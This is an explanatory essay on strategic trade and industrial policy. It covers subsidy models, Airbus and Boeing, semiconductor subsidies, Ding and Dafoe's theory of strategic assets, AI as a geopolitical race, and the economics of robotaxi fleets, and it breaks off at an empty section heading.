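This weakens the link between few sellers and state support, because the subsidy benefits the country even in an industry that starts with nine firms and no rent. State support is still linked to entry costs, because the gain in this example is always a third of the fixed cost. If the fixed cost were 6 instead of 600, the country would gain only 2. Etro finds that as fixed costs approach zero, the best policy approaches free trade.

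The outcome when many governments subsidise is also different in his model. With the same numbers, four countries would each end up subsidising one firm, and one unsubsidised firm would survive. Each of the four countries would gain 200. The others would lose nothing, because their firms were earning no profit and the price is the same. There is no prisoner's dilemma, but governments could well race for the four places, since nothing in the model determines which countries get them.

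The result holds only if each government limits its subsidy to a fixed set of firms. If any firm that sets up in the country can claim the subsidy, new ones will enter until the profit is gone. If products are identical and unit costs don't rise with output, the best subsidy is large enough to keep every foreign firm out, which other governments would be unlikely to accept without responding.

### Competition for the same engineers

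A government that subsidises one industry may harm another. Brander describes a model by Dixit and Gene Grossman in which several industries, each with one home and one foreign firm, need scientists from the same limited pool. A subsidised firm can expand only by hiring scientists away from the other industries.

Suppose the home country has two industries like the one in the first example and earns 1,600 from each. A subsidy raises output in one from 40 to 60, but the scientists for the extra 20 units come from the other, where output falls to 20. The country now earns 1,800 from the subsidised industry and 1,000 from the other, so its total income falls from 3,200 to 2,800.

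If the industries are all alike, giving each the same subsidy achieves nothing, since the number of scientists is fixed. A government can gain only by picking the industries where a subsidy would shift the most profit. The case for subsidies is somewhat stronger if firms can replace some of the scientists with other workers. It is also stronger if scientists can move between countries, because governments can then use subsidies to compete for them. Brander cites a study by Ulph and Winters in which research subsidies are attractive because they draw scientists and engineers from abroad.

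### Subsidising research

In many industries with high entry costs, firms compete through research before they compete through output. Spencer and Brander's *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (1983) models this in three stages. Governments set research subsidies, firms decide how much research to do, and then firms choose how much to produce. Firms already spend more on research than would minimise their costs, because lower costs discourage the rival. Each government still gains by subsidising its firm's research further, but both countries lose if both governments do it.

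Spencer and Brander let firms choose any amount of research, but the stakes can be higher when research comes as one large project. Suppose that, in the original two-firm market, a project costing 500 would reduce a firm's unit cost by 9. If only one firm does it, it earns 1,616 after paying for the project and its rival earns 1,369. If both do it, each earns 1,349. So each firm wants to do the project only if the other doesn't.

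If the foreign firm seems likely to go first, the home government can promise its own firm 50 towards the project. The home firm will then go ahead whatever its rival does, and the foreign firm does better to give up. The home country earns 1,616 instead of 1,369, a gain of 247 for a subsidy of 50. In the earlier example, a gain of 200 required a subsidy of 1,800. But if the foreign government makes the same promise, both firms do the project and each country earns 1,349, compared with 1,600 if neither government had made it.

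Research subsidies are also less vulnerable to Eaton and Grossman's objection. Brander reports that Bagwell and Staiger found such subsidies can benefit the country that grants them under both price and quantity competition, as long as research lowers a firm's expected costs without making those costs more uncertain. Research subsidies are also easier to reconcile with trade rules. When Brander wrote in 1995, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade banned export subsidies but not research subsidies.

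In a race for a single patent, however, Etro finds that a government should tax its own firm's research if the number of firms is fixed, because each firm's spending provokes the others to spend more and a slower race would leave them all with more profit. If new firms can enter freely, he again favours a subsidy.

### What a government would need to know

To set the right subsidy, a government needs to know the firms' costs, how customers respond to prices and how the firms compete. The firms know most of this better than the government does, and they have reasons to mislead it. In Brander's version of the model with linear demand, the best subsidy falls by 50 cents for every extra dollar of the home firm's unit cost, so a firm that wants a larger subsidy has an incentive to understate its costs.

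This also means the firms most in need of help are the worst ones to subsidise. Governments often support firms that are behind, and profit shifting doesn't explain this well. Governments may expect the firm to catch up or care about something other than profit.

In a model by Larry Qiu that Brander describes, a government that does not know its home firm's costs can offer a menu of subsidies. Under quantity competition, a low-cost firm and a high-cost firm choose different subsidies, so the choice reveals the home firm's costs to both the government and the foreign firm. Under price competition, the government does better to offer the same terms to either type of firm, so that the foreign firm does not learn which type it faces.

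It can still be hard to tell from the outside whether firms compete on price or quantity. *Inferring Conduct to Guide Strategic Trade Policy* (Bian, Head and Orr, 2025) gives the example of airlines, which post prices but also decide how many flights to run and how large the planes are. In another of the paper's examples, a country with the larger of two exporting firms loses about 1.5 percent of its income from the market if it taxes exports when the firms actually compete on quantity, and 4.4 percent if it subsidises exports when they actually compete on price. If the buying country also has a small local producer, the loss from the mistaken subsidy can exceed 20 percent.

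The proposed way to tell whether firms compete on price or quantity is to estimate customers' sensitivity to price in two ways. The first estimate uses tariffs, prices and sales, and is valid however the firms compete. The second also assumes one type of competition and uses the firms' pricing as further evidence. If the assumption is right, the two estimates should be close. A cautious government would act only when a statistical test rejected one type of competition and not the other, while a bolder one would always act on whichever type gave the closer match.

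Bian and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated markets. The bolder approach produced larger gains on average, but they varied more. When the simulated firms competed on price, the average gain was close to 4 percent as long as the government had data from more than 500 export markets. With data from fewer than 200 markets, the bolder approach sometimes picked the wrong type of competition. The researchers have not yet applied the method to a real industry, and they warn against reading their results as an argument for more intervention.

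Their simulations also include an exception to the rule that governments should subsidise exports when firms compete on quantity. Under the demand curve they use, a foreign firm with more than half the market produces more when a smaller rival does. In their two-firm example, the country with the smaller firm should therefore tax its exports whether the firms compete on price or quantity.

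## Aircraft and chips: what happened where the world had room for few producers

*Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman, 1987) explains strategic trade policy with an example in which the world has room for only one maker of a 150-seat passenger jet, and a subsidy decides which company it is. Boeing and Airbus could each build the plane, but only for export, so each region's gain is its own firm's profit. A firm with the market to itself earns 100 above the normal return on its capital. If both build, each loses 5. The table lists Boeing's profit first.

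| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing builds** | −5 and −5 | 100 and 0 |
| **Boeing stays out** | 0 and 100 | 0 and 0 |

Boeing has a head start, so it builds and Airbus stays out. Suppose that before Boeing commits itself, European governments promise Airbus 10 for building the plane, whatever Boeing does. Airbus would then earn 5 even if Boeing also built, so it will certainly build. Boeing would lose 5 if it built too, so it stays out. Airbus ends up with 110, including the subsidy of 10, and the profit of 100 that Boeing would have earned goes to Europe instead of America.

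The subsidy only works if Boeing would lose money when both firms build. If Boeing's costs were slightly lower, so that it earned 5 instead of losing 5, it would build anyway. Airbus would then make 5, including the 10 it received from taxpayers, leaving Europe 5 worse off. A larger subsidy wouldn't help, because it would only move more money from European taxpayers to Airbus. Macmillan's textbook notes, *High-Technology Export Subsidies*, give a variant in which Boeing has a cost advantage and a subsidy of 25 also leaves Europe worse off.

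The American government could also promise Boeing 10. Both firms would then build in a market with room for only one, and each region would lose 5. Unlike in Brander and Spencer's model, a government facing a rival that will never back down does better to give up, because it avoids that loss. This is closer to a game of chicken than to a prisoner's dilemma.

### Airbus against Boeing

Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, studied European governments' support for Airbus. Airbus, founded in 1970, borrowed from its sponsoring governments on terms that required repayment only if it made a profit. Its first plane, the A300, was a medium-range jet with two aisles. There was already some evidence that the markets for wide-bodied jets were small. McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed had introduced three-engine jets that were close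 substitutes, and both companies lost heavily. Lockheed then stopped making civil aircraft.

Boeing's competing plane was the 767. In the simulation, each firm spends $1.5 billion on development, and each doubling of its total output cuts its production cost per plane by about 13 percent. Airbus sells from 1979 and Boeing from 1982, and they compete on quantity. Baldwin and Krugman chose the remaining costs so that the model matched the market in 1984, when a plane sold for about $50 million and Airbus had 39.6 percent of sales. This required assuming that Airbus's production costs were 17.2 percent higher than Boeing's for the same number of planes. They then removed Airbus from the model and compared the results.

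Without Airbus, Boeing would have charged $63 million to $70 million a plane. The table shows the effects of Airbus's entry in billions of 1974 dollars, with future amounts discounted at 5 percent a year.

| | Buyers' gain | Cost to taxpayers or to Boeing | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1.43 | 1.47 | −0.04 |
| United States | 2.30 | 5.28 | −2.98 |
| Rest of the world | 1.81 | 0 | 1.81 |

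Europe roughly broke even. The A300 lost money even if its owners required no return on their investment, but Europe gained from cheaper planes. Krugman's example leaves out this gain because it assumes that neither region buys planes. The subsidy also failed to keep Boeing out. The three regions together lost about $1.2 billion, mainly because Boeing's profit on the 767 fell from $6.3 billion to $1.0 billion.

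Europe's result depends heavily on the assumptions. With a discount rate of 3 percent, it gains over $0.5 billion, and with 10 percent it loses almost $0.9 billion. If airlines are less sensitive to price, the subsidy costs $0.3 billion and European buyers gain nearly $2 billion. If they are more sensitive, the subsidy costs about $2 billion and buyers gain about half that. The main simulation also assumes that airlines unable to buy an A300 between 1979 and 1981 would have waited for the 767. If they would have bought nothing instead, Europe gains about $1 billion.

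In comments published with the paper, Richard Harris objected that Boeing also received government help through its military work, and Catherine Mann pointed out that McDonnell Douglas might have entered if Airbus had not. Mann also argued that a manufacturer keeps learning from one generation of planes to the next. If so, a study of the A300 alone would miss much of what Europe was paying for. American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing* makes this larger case for Airbus. The advocacy group cites a 12 to 15 percent manufacturing cost advantage for Airbus over Boeing by the 1990s, the reverse of the gap in the simulation. But it blames much of Boeing's decline on Boeing's own decisions to outsource, cut research and return cash to investors, which European governments could not have counted on in 1970.

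### Subsidy limits, the A380 and the WTO

Governments also helped Airbus after its planes were in production. Germany, for example, protected its Airbus partner against a weak dollar, which according to Klepper cost about 240 million Deutschmarks in 1990. In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to ban production subsidies and to limit direct support to 33 percent of a plane's development cost.

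*Airbus versus Boeing revisited* (Irwin and Pavcnik, 2004) compared aircraft prices before and after the agreement. Prices were 3.7 percent higher afterwards, after adjusting for economic growth, oil prices, market concentration and the general trend. An increase of that size is consistent with a 5 percent rise in the cost of producing each plane. Boeing's prices rose about as much as Airbus's. This comparison can't prove that the agreement caused the increase, but if it did, airlines had been receiving part of the subsidies as lower prices.

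Their 2001 working paper of the same title also estimates that the share of the price left after production costs fell from 36 percent in the early 1970s to 15 percent in the late 1990s, assuming that the firms compete on price and ignoring learning. The results were similar when the firms were assumed to compete on quantity. Eaton and Grossman's objection may therefore matter less for aircraft than for other products. Irwin and Pavcnik suggest that a firm with several models has less reason to start a price war, because a discount on one model takes sales from the others.

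This also meant that the A380, Airbus's very large jet, could both help and hurt Airbus. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were expected to pay about a third of its estimated $12 billion development cost. In the 2001 simulation, the A380 takes up to 14 percent of the Boeing 747's share of the long-range market, but takes even more from Airbus's own A330 and A340. Airbus sells one A380 a year at the list price, 38 at a 20 percent discount and 177 at a 30 percent discount. At the 20 percent discount, it would sell 760 over twenty years. Airbus delivered 251 before ending production in 2021, as airlines turned to smaller long-range jets.

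The 1992 agreement broke down in 2004, and each side took the other to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2019 the WTO authorised the United States to impose countermeasures worth $7.5 billion a year over subsidies to Airbus, which the US trade office described as by far the largest award in WTO history. In 2020 a WTO arbitrator set the European Union's award over subsidies to Boeing at $3.99 billion a year. The EU had claimed $12 billion in 2012 and just over $10 billion in 2019, according to FlightGlobal. The two sides suspended the resulting tariffs in 2021.

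These awards measure harm to the other side's trade, not the size of the subsidies. Even the harm is hard to measure. Neven and Sykes (2014), in *United States Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft*, point out that airlines negotiate each purchase individually. If Boeing already has the lowest costs of any bidder, a subsidy to Boeing increases its profit without taking a sale from Airbus or lowering Airbus's price.

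### Further entrants

Canada and China have since tried to add a third large manufacturer. Oatley (2019), in *A State-Centered Approach to Trade Politics*, describes the dispute over the C Series, a smaller jet by the Canadian firm Bombardier. Canada contributed about $1.6 billion of the jet's estimated $6 billion cost. The United States proposed a steep tariff to offset the support, and Canada and Britain threatened to stop buying Boeing fighter jets. The tariff never took effect. But Bombardier was short of money, and in 2018 it sold Airbus a majority stake in the programme for one Canadian dollar, so the world still had two large manufacturers.

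Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2020 that COMAC, China's state-owned aircraft manufacturer, had received between $49 billion and $72 billion in state and state-related support. That is several times the A300 subsidy even after adjusting for inflation, though it covers more than one aircraft. COMAC's C919, a competitor to the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737, began carrying passengers in 2023. By the end of 2024 COMAC had delivered fewer than twenty of them, while Airbus delivered 766 aircraft in 2024 alone.

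COMAC has an advantage that Bombardier lacked, because China's largest airlines are state-owned and can serve as its customers. Krugman notes that protecting a large home market can work like an export subsidy, since it raises the domestic firm's profit and lowers the foreign firm's if both enter the market. But COMAC has yet to show it could survive without that protection, and the C919 depends on engines from a joint venture between GE and the French company Safran.

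### Japan's memory chips

Krugman argued in 1984 that a protected home market could also help firms export by letting them learn faster. In a study Brander describes, he and Baldwin tested this on 16K memory chips, which each held about 16,000 bits. The chips were a good test because experience improved production quickly. Their price fell from $46 each in 1976 to less than a dollar by 1984. Baldwin and Krugman assumed that each doubling of a firm's output cut its unit cost by about 18 percent.

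Because they could not observe Japan's trade barriers directly, they assumed that American firms competed in Japan as they did at home and calculated what barrier would explain the firms' sales there. They arrived at a tariff of about 26 percent. In the simulation, removing this barrier eliminates the Japanese industry.

Japan was nevertheless worse off with protection. The industry was close to a natural monopoly, so with each additional firm, every firm produced less, learned more slowly and had higher costs, which Japanese buyers bore. If both countries had instead imposed tariffs of 100 percent, enough to end trade in the chips between them, American welfare would have changed only modestly, but Japan would have suffered significantly.

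The simulation could not have shown Japan gaining profits, because Baldwin and Krugman assumed that firms only just covered their costs. It also covered only one generation of chips. Japanese firms went on to dominate the world memory market in the 1980s, and some of what they learned from 16K chips presumably helped. Samsung and other rivals later overtook them, and Elpida, Japan's last large maker of the main type of computer memory, went bankrupt in 2012. The American company Micron bought it the following year.

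### Chip factories in the 2020s

In the early 2000s more than twenty companies could make the most advanced processors. By the early 2020s only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and Intel were still trying to, and a new factory could cost $20 billion. In 2019 Taiwan had 92 percent of the most advanced manufacturing capacity and South Korea had the rest, according to a report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association.

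Governments responded with large subsidies. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing, plus a tax credit. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 aimed to mobilise €43 billion of public and private money and to raise Europe's share of world production to 20 percent by 2030. Japan offered TSMC about ¥1.2 trillion for two factories and by 2025 had committed more than ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus, a new company that hopes to make leading-edge chips. In 2024 China added a third phase to its national chip fund, with registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

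The early results are uneven. TSMC began large-scale production in both Arizona and Japan at the end of 2024. The United States had awarded Intel up to $7.9 billion, but the company delayed its Ohio factories. In 2025 it also cancelled a factory in Germany, for which the government there had promised about €10 billion. In August 2025 the American government converted most of its remaining support for Intel into a stake of about 10 percent. The European Court of Auditors warned in 2025 that the EU was very unlikely to reach its target, citing a forecast of 11.7 percent by 2030.

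Profit shifting can explain support for Intel or Rapidus better than support for TSMC. American and Japanese taxpayers helped pay for TSMC's factories, but most of the profit goes to shareholders elsewhere. The United States and Japan get production within their borders and perhaps some of TSMC's knowledge.

Whether that knowledge stays in the country matters a great deal. Krugman thought it was most likely to stay where people pass it on in person, as in Silicon Valley. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, found that memory-chip firms learned about three times as much from making a chip themselves as from another firm making one. But they learned as much from foreign firms as from other firms in their own country.

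Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*. Their preliminary estimates suggest that learning by doing is smaller than commonly believed and that much of it crosses borders, partly because chip designers work with factories in several countries. This weakens the case for subsidising a national chip industry to keep its knowledge at home, and makes one country's subsidy less harmful to others. They add that firms can withhold their technology, which could shrink these spillovers. Export controls could have the same effect.

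### Did states back concentrated industries, and did they gain?

Governments spent heavily on aircraft and advanced chips, as the argument about industry structure predicts. But these industries are well known partly because governments subsidised them, so we can't conclude from them that governments generally prefer industries with few firms. Lobbying can win support for an industry of any structure. Krugman's own examples of policy captured by special interests are American sugar and lumber, which have many producers. A fair test needs to include industries that governments could have supported but mostly did not.

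The evidence that sponsors gained is weaker. Europe roughly broke even on the A300 in the main simulation, Japan lost on 16K chips, and it is too early to judge the chip factories of the 2020s. Brander also reports estimates by the economist Anthony Venables for nine European industries. The best possible tariff raised welfare by more than 2.5 percent of spending on the product in only one of them, and export subsidies did even less. Yet these policies can greatly affect where production takes place. A government that mainly wanted an aircraft or chip industry at home could consider both Airbus and Japan's chip protection successful.

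When governments sponsor new firms, it also becomes harder to tell how many firms an industry has room for. Two companies made medium-range wide-bodied jets in 1985, but Baldwin and Krugman thought the market might support only one without government help. Krugman describes the same problem in European telephone equipment, where each country bought from its own suppliers and none of them reached an efficient scale. The more governments race, the more a count of existing firms could overstate how many the industry would support without their help.

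## Why security and dependence can matter more than profit

The most plausible aim of the American and Japanese subsidies to TSMC was to have chips made at home in case a war, an embargo or an earthquake cut off the supply from Taiwan. Profit shifting is a poor explanation for them.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, include both profit and dependence in a general theory of which goods and technologies deserve a government's attention. Governments have long called certain industries "strategic" without explaining what they mean. China's "Made in China 2025" plan, for example, gave priority to ten strategic industries, and the plan became a main target of the American trade complaint of March 2018. Ding and Dafoe propose a formula:

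strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization.

### What the three factors mean

Importance is how much an asset contributes to economic or military strength. Freight transport, for example, matters more than high fashion.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those making the decision. A firm that does basic research pays the whole cost, but other firms get much of the benefit, so firms do too little research. Armed services can have the same problem. The German navy began working on radar in the early 1930s but did not tell the air force. According to Ding and Dafoe, German radar detected British bombers two days after Britain declared war, but no German fighters took off to intercept them.

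Nationalization here means how much the externality helps or harms one country relative to its rivals, and does not refer to state ownership. Advances in basic medicine score low because they soon benefit everyone, although a government may still have good reason to fund them.

Ding and Dafoe multiply the three factors because an asset needs all of them to be strategic. If they added them, an asset could score highly just by being very important. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry platoons, but most countries can easily make or buy such weapons, so its externality is close to zero, and so is its strategic level. Brewing also has a low strategic level because beer has little effect on national power, even though a new technique might give experienced brewers a large advantage over newcomers.

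Even nuclear weapons may rate low on externality, because governments already give them so much attention that little is left to correct. The formula therefore identifies where a government needs to step in, not how powerful a technology is. It has no units, and Ding and Dafoe use it as a checklist rather than to calculate scores.

### Aircraft engines, railways and nitrates

Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality that can make an asset strategic. One of these, the cumulative logic, applies where scale, experience or an early start makes entry difficult. Aircraft engines are their main example, since China's defence firms still lagged behind the leading producers despite government support. The cumulative logic covers the rents studied in strategic-trade theory, but also military knowledge that nobody sells. Much of the knowledge needed to build a stealth fighter is in the shared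 experience of large organisations, so a rival could not get it by stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers.

The infrastructure logic applies when an asset benefits much of the economy or the armed forces but its developers capture only part of the gain. Between 1850 and 1890, American railways let workers move to new jobs, factories serve larger markets and wholesalers distribute food over long distances. An industry can have such effects regardless of how many firms it has.

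The dependency logic applies where a country has to keep buying something essential from a few suppliers. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. During the war, the British blockade cut Germany off from that supply. Ding and Dafoe note that Germany might have lost much sooner if it had not learned to make synthetic nitrogen.

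The table gives their examples of assets that have one, two or all three of the factors.

| | Important only | Important, with an externality | Important, with an externality that favours one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cumulative** | Steel since the 1990s | ITER, a 35-nation fusion project | Aircraft engines since 1945 |
| **Infrastructure** | Real estate | Publications in basic science | Genetic engineering techniques since 1980 |
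| **Dependency** | Wheat | Ozone | Chips since 1980 |

Steel lost its strategic standing because its production methods became standard and spread between countries, which made experience less of an advantage. American officials protected supercomputers more than steel, even though the steel market was far larger. Experience with one generation of supercomputers helped a firm build the next, and early sales helped it build a software library that rivals lacked. By 1993, American firms had 85 percent of the European public-sector market for supercomputers. Chips have kept their strategic standing longer than most maturing technologies because each new generation gives producers something new to learn.

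The theory describes what governments should treat as strategic, which may be very different from what they protect. In 2018 the Trump administration imposed tariffs on imported steel, citing national security.

### Paying for a producer that earns no rent

Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing access to an imported component would cost a country $10 billion. The firms that buy it would bear $2 billion of that, and their customers, their workers and the armed forces would bear the rest. A domestic plant would cost $200 million a year more than importing. If the chance of a cut-off is 3 percent a year, the plant would save the country $300 million a year on average but save the buyers only $60 million. The buyers would keep importing, so the government has a reason to pay for the plant even if it never earns a profit.

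Now suppose suppliers in several other countries could replace the missing imports within weeks, so that a cut-off would cost only $100 million. The plant would not be worth its cost even if a cut-off happened every year. An open and competitive supply therefore removes this motive as well as the rents. A good substitute or a large stockpile has the same effect, although Ding and Dafoe point out that countries use too much oil to stockpile it easily.

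In November 1988 the American company Avtex announced that it was closing because of foreign competition. It was the only producer of a rayon fibre needed for missiles and rockets. The government could have certified other sources, but that would have taken longer than the remaining supply would last. Officials and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal to keep Avtex open. A firm about to close because it can't compete is not earning rents, so profit shifting could not have justified the rescue. The case also shows that a domestic producer does not guarantee a secure supply if there is only one.

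Fear of being cut off from supplies does not necessarily lead to a race. A country that wants a secure supply needs a working plant, and it doesn't matter much if a rival's plant is better. If two governments each build one, both become less exposed. An ally's plant may also be good enough, which would save the cost of supporting a national champion.

The incentive to race is stronger when a government wants to be able to cut other countries off from a supply. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that one state can cut others off. In 1941, Japan depended on the United States for 80 percent of its oil, and the American embargo had devastating effects on the Japanese military. A state that controls a chokepoint has a reason to stop others from developing their own supply, but its threats give them more reason to develop one.

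Using a chokepoint can also weaken it. When Ding and Dafoe wrote, American firms had about half the world market for chipmaking machines. Restricting exports to China could slow its military progress, but European and Japanese firms could take the lost sales and use the revenue to catch up. The restriction therefore fits the dependency logic but conflicts with the cumulative logic, which favors selling as much as possible.

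### What the United States protected from Japan

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, American officials and researchers published dozens of lists of "critical technologies", largely because they feared Japan was overtaking the United States. Ding and Dafoe compare these judgements with their own theory. One government body created to identify critical technologies gave no criteria and left the choice to thirteen people from government and industry. Official trade statistics counted scales and cash registers as "high-tech" because they belonged to the same industry category as computers.

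Machine tools are the most relevant case for the link between concentration and state support. In 1986 the United States negotiated five-year limits on machine tool exports from Japan and several other countries. The American industry had many firms and was not highly concentrated, which made it harder to organise a lobby, and its workers could find other jobs fairly easily. Ding and Dafoe conclude that the United States acted mainly because the industry was important to defence. A government can therefore protect an industry with many domestic producers if it worries enough about foreign ones.

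They still consider the policy a mistake. Many countries could make standard machine tools, and the limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were reducing America's dependence on Japan. They think officials should have focused on a few specialised machines, such as grinders for ceramics, where Japan dominated American imports.

Avoiding foreign suppliers altogether would have made supply more secure, but it would also have left the armed forces with worse equipment. Imported chips, fibre optics and structural materials were among the components that were improving American weapons the most.

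Ding and Dafoe selected these examples to illustrate their theory and acknowledge that the case does not prove it. Many other things affected American and Japanese power, including Japan's long economic slump, so no one can isolate the effect of choosing the wrong industries.

### Why wide use may matter more than being first

Ding has since argued that governments pay too much attention to who leads new industries. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving and work together with other inventions. Nearly every sector of the economy could use them, as he explained in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*. He argues that a country gains economic power over its rivals mainly by adopting such a technology more widely than they do, wherever it was invented.

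Suppose dominating a new industry raises a country's total output by 1 percent. If a general-purpose technology instead makes the firms that adopt it 5 percent more productive, and those firms produce 60 percent of the country's output, total output rises by 3 percent. A rival gains only 1 percent if the firms that adopt the technology produce 20 percent of its output. Either country can get these gains without having invented the technology or having a firm that sells it.

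*Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses the historical cases in Ding's book and includes his reply to criticisms. In the First Industrial Revolution, Britain gained its lead by spreading machinery through many industries. It had many engineers and mechanics, some of whom learned at evening lectures. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the most celebrated chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely and pulled ahead in productivity.

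Japan is the most informative case because the two theories predict different results. It led the world in several electronics industries in the 1980s, so it should have overtaken the United States if leading new industries mattered most. But American firms outside electronics adopted computers faster than Japanese ones did, and the United States had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

A new technology can take decades to spread widely. According to *Engines of Power* (2021), which applies the argument to military power, factories got most of the benefit of electricity only after they rebuilt their systems to give each machine its own motor. A country that was a year or two late in generating electricity could easily catch up. Ding said in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that he concentrates on economic power because a country can convert it into other kinds, including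 military strength.

On this view, a commodity-like technology can greatly affect national power even though its suppliers earn little. A government would do better to train engineers and help firms adopt the technology than to subsidise a national champion. Countries would still compete, since power depends on relative productivity, but they would have little reason to hurry to be first. Ding and Dafoe had already argued that the infrastructure logic was the most important of the three for AI, and that policymakers focused too much on dependency.

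### Objections to the diffusion theory

Drezner objects that we can identify general-purpose technologies only in hindsight, and that few politicians will invest in something that takes decades to produce benefits. Ding replies that researchers have found ways to spot such technologies early, for example by counting how many fields have patents that mention them. He also thinks the theory can help governments avoid mistakes, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

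Drezner also finds the theory apolitical. Ding accepts that its treatment of politics needs more work and notes that the benefits of wide adoption are spread across many groups, while support for a leading industry benefits fewer. This could explain why governments compete over leading industries even if Ding is right that they shouldn't. A few large firms that expect to gain from a subsidy are easier to organise than thousands of firms that might each become slightly more productive.

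Kang argues that Japan was too small to catch up. He puts America's population at nearly three times Japan's, though Ding says it was about twice. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's income per person reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total economy reached 71 percent. But with half the population and 85 percent of the income per person, Japan's economy would have been only about 43 percent as large as America's, so the two figures must be based on different ways of comparing prices. Kang also blames Japan's failure to reform its economy. Neither explanation rules out slow adoption of computers as a cause, but both make Japan weaker evidence for Ding's theory.

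Wei and Solingen ask whether relying on foreign platforms and standards could create bottlenecks. This makes dependence a concern again, because being cut off from a technology does more damage once most of the economy uses it. Adopting a technology widely without a domestic supplier is fairly safe if there are many foreign suppliers but risky if there are only two. Ding's theory therefore weakens the case for leading an industry more than the case for having a secure supply.

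### If AI gives a lasting or military advantage

Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If AI systems could largely install and adapt themselves, a country would depend less on its supply of trained engineers and more on access to the best systems.

A lead in AI might also last longer than a lead in earlier technologies if AI speeds up AI research. Dafoe raised this possibility in 2018, when he listed AI research among the areas where a laboratory might develop superhuman abilities. Suppose one country is six months ahead, and its systems let it do two years' worth of research in one year, while its rival does 18 months' worth. After that year, the lead has grown to twelve months. Being first would then be very valuable, unless the rival could quickly copy the results.

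Dafoe wrote that once AI gives a strategic military benefit, the logic of international security "will likely dominate, or at least heavily shape" economic considerations. A state that saw general AI as a critical military asset might try to take control of research and stop its open publication.

A military race can happen without an oligopoly, but the number of suppliers would still affect how long a lead lasted. Ding and Dafoe expect advanced militaries to struggle to keep a lead in uses of AI that build directly on open civilian research, such as image recognition for reconnaissance. A lead could last longer in complex weapon systems, where much of the work is integrating the AI with the rest of the system.

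Nuclear weapons limit what even a large lead in AI could achieve. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people, would not enable a country to reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces or block every missile. Nobody could test such a plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from outside networks. A state with a far stronger economy and army therefore still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. This argument does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons and does not rule out a lasting economic lead.

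Governments may also act on a mistaken belief about what AI can do. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state might attack to stop a rival from gaining the ability to disarm it, even if that ability is technically impossible.

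## Autonomous vehicles: a costly industry with few survivors

Around the start of 2018, *The state of the autonomous road race*, from the business school IMD, listed six leaders in autonomous driving: the carmakers GM, Ford and Volkswagen, and the challengers Tesla, Uber and Waymo. Of the six, only Tesla and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, still run robotaxis on driving systems they developed themselves. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Ford and Volkswagen closed their shared developer, Argo AI, in 2022, and GM stopped funding robotaxis at its subsidiary Cruise in 2024.

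These exits fit the prediction that the industry has room for only a few firms. But several Chinese companies have since built fleets of a thousand cars or more, and the two that publish separate accounts are still losing money.

### Where the money goes

The car itself is now a fairly small part of the cost, even with its cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Baidu said in 2024 that its newest robotaxi cost about $28,000, so a thousand would cost about $28 million. By comparison, GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise in eight years.

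Much of the remaining spending goes to engineers, computing and testing. Companies employ people for years to sit behind the wheel while the system drives. They then rerun recordings of these drives in simulation with small changes, such as a cyclist who brakes a second later. By 2020 Waymo's system had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation. Simulated miles are cheap, but a simulator may leave out situations its designers didn't imagine, so companies still need to test on real roads.

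Proving that the cars are safe takes even more driving. American roads have about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 5 percent chance of covering 250 million miles without a death, so a company would need to drive roughly that far without a death to be 95 percent confident that its cars are safer than average. Baidu (2026) reports that the fully driverless cars of its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had covered about 150 million miles by August 2026.

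Companies therefore count less serious crashes too. Baidu reports about one airbag deployment for every 14.4 million kilometres. A rival that had driven only 1 million kilometres would probably have had none, even if its cars had such crashes five times as often. Companies with the largest fleets have the best evidence to show a regulator and the most recordings of rare events to learn from.

Driverless cars also need remote assistants to advise them in situations their software can't handle, for example when a lorry blocks the road. According to a 2023 opinion piece in the Taipei Times, staff at Cruise intervened once every 6 to 8 kilometres. When cars need help that often, the company has replaced drivers with a smaller number of office staff, whose total wages grow with the fleet.

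Some costs recur in every city. A company has to map the streets, persuade local officials, and find depots where staff can charge, clean and repair the cars. Baidu's depot in Dubai, the base for a planned fleet of more than 1,000 cars, covers 2,000 square metres. A small fleet is also inefficient, because the nearest free car may be far from the next passenger. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that even Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California.

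### What the companies have spent and built

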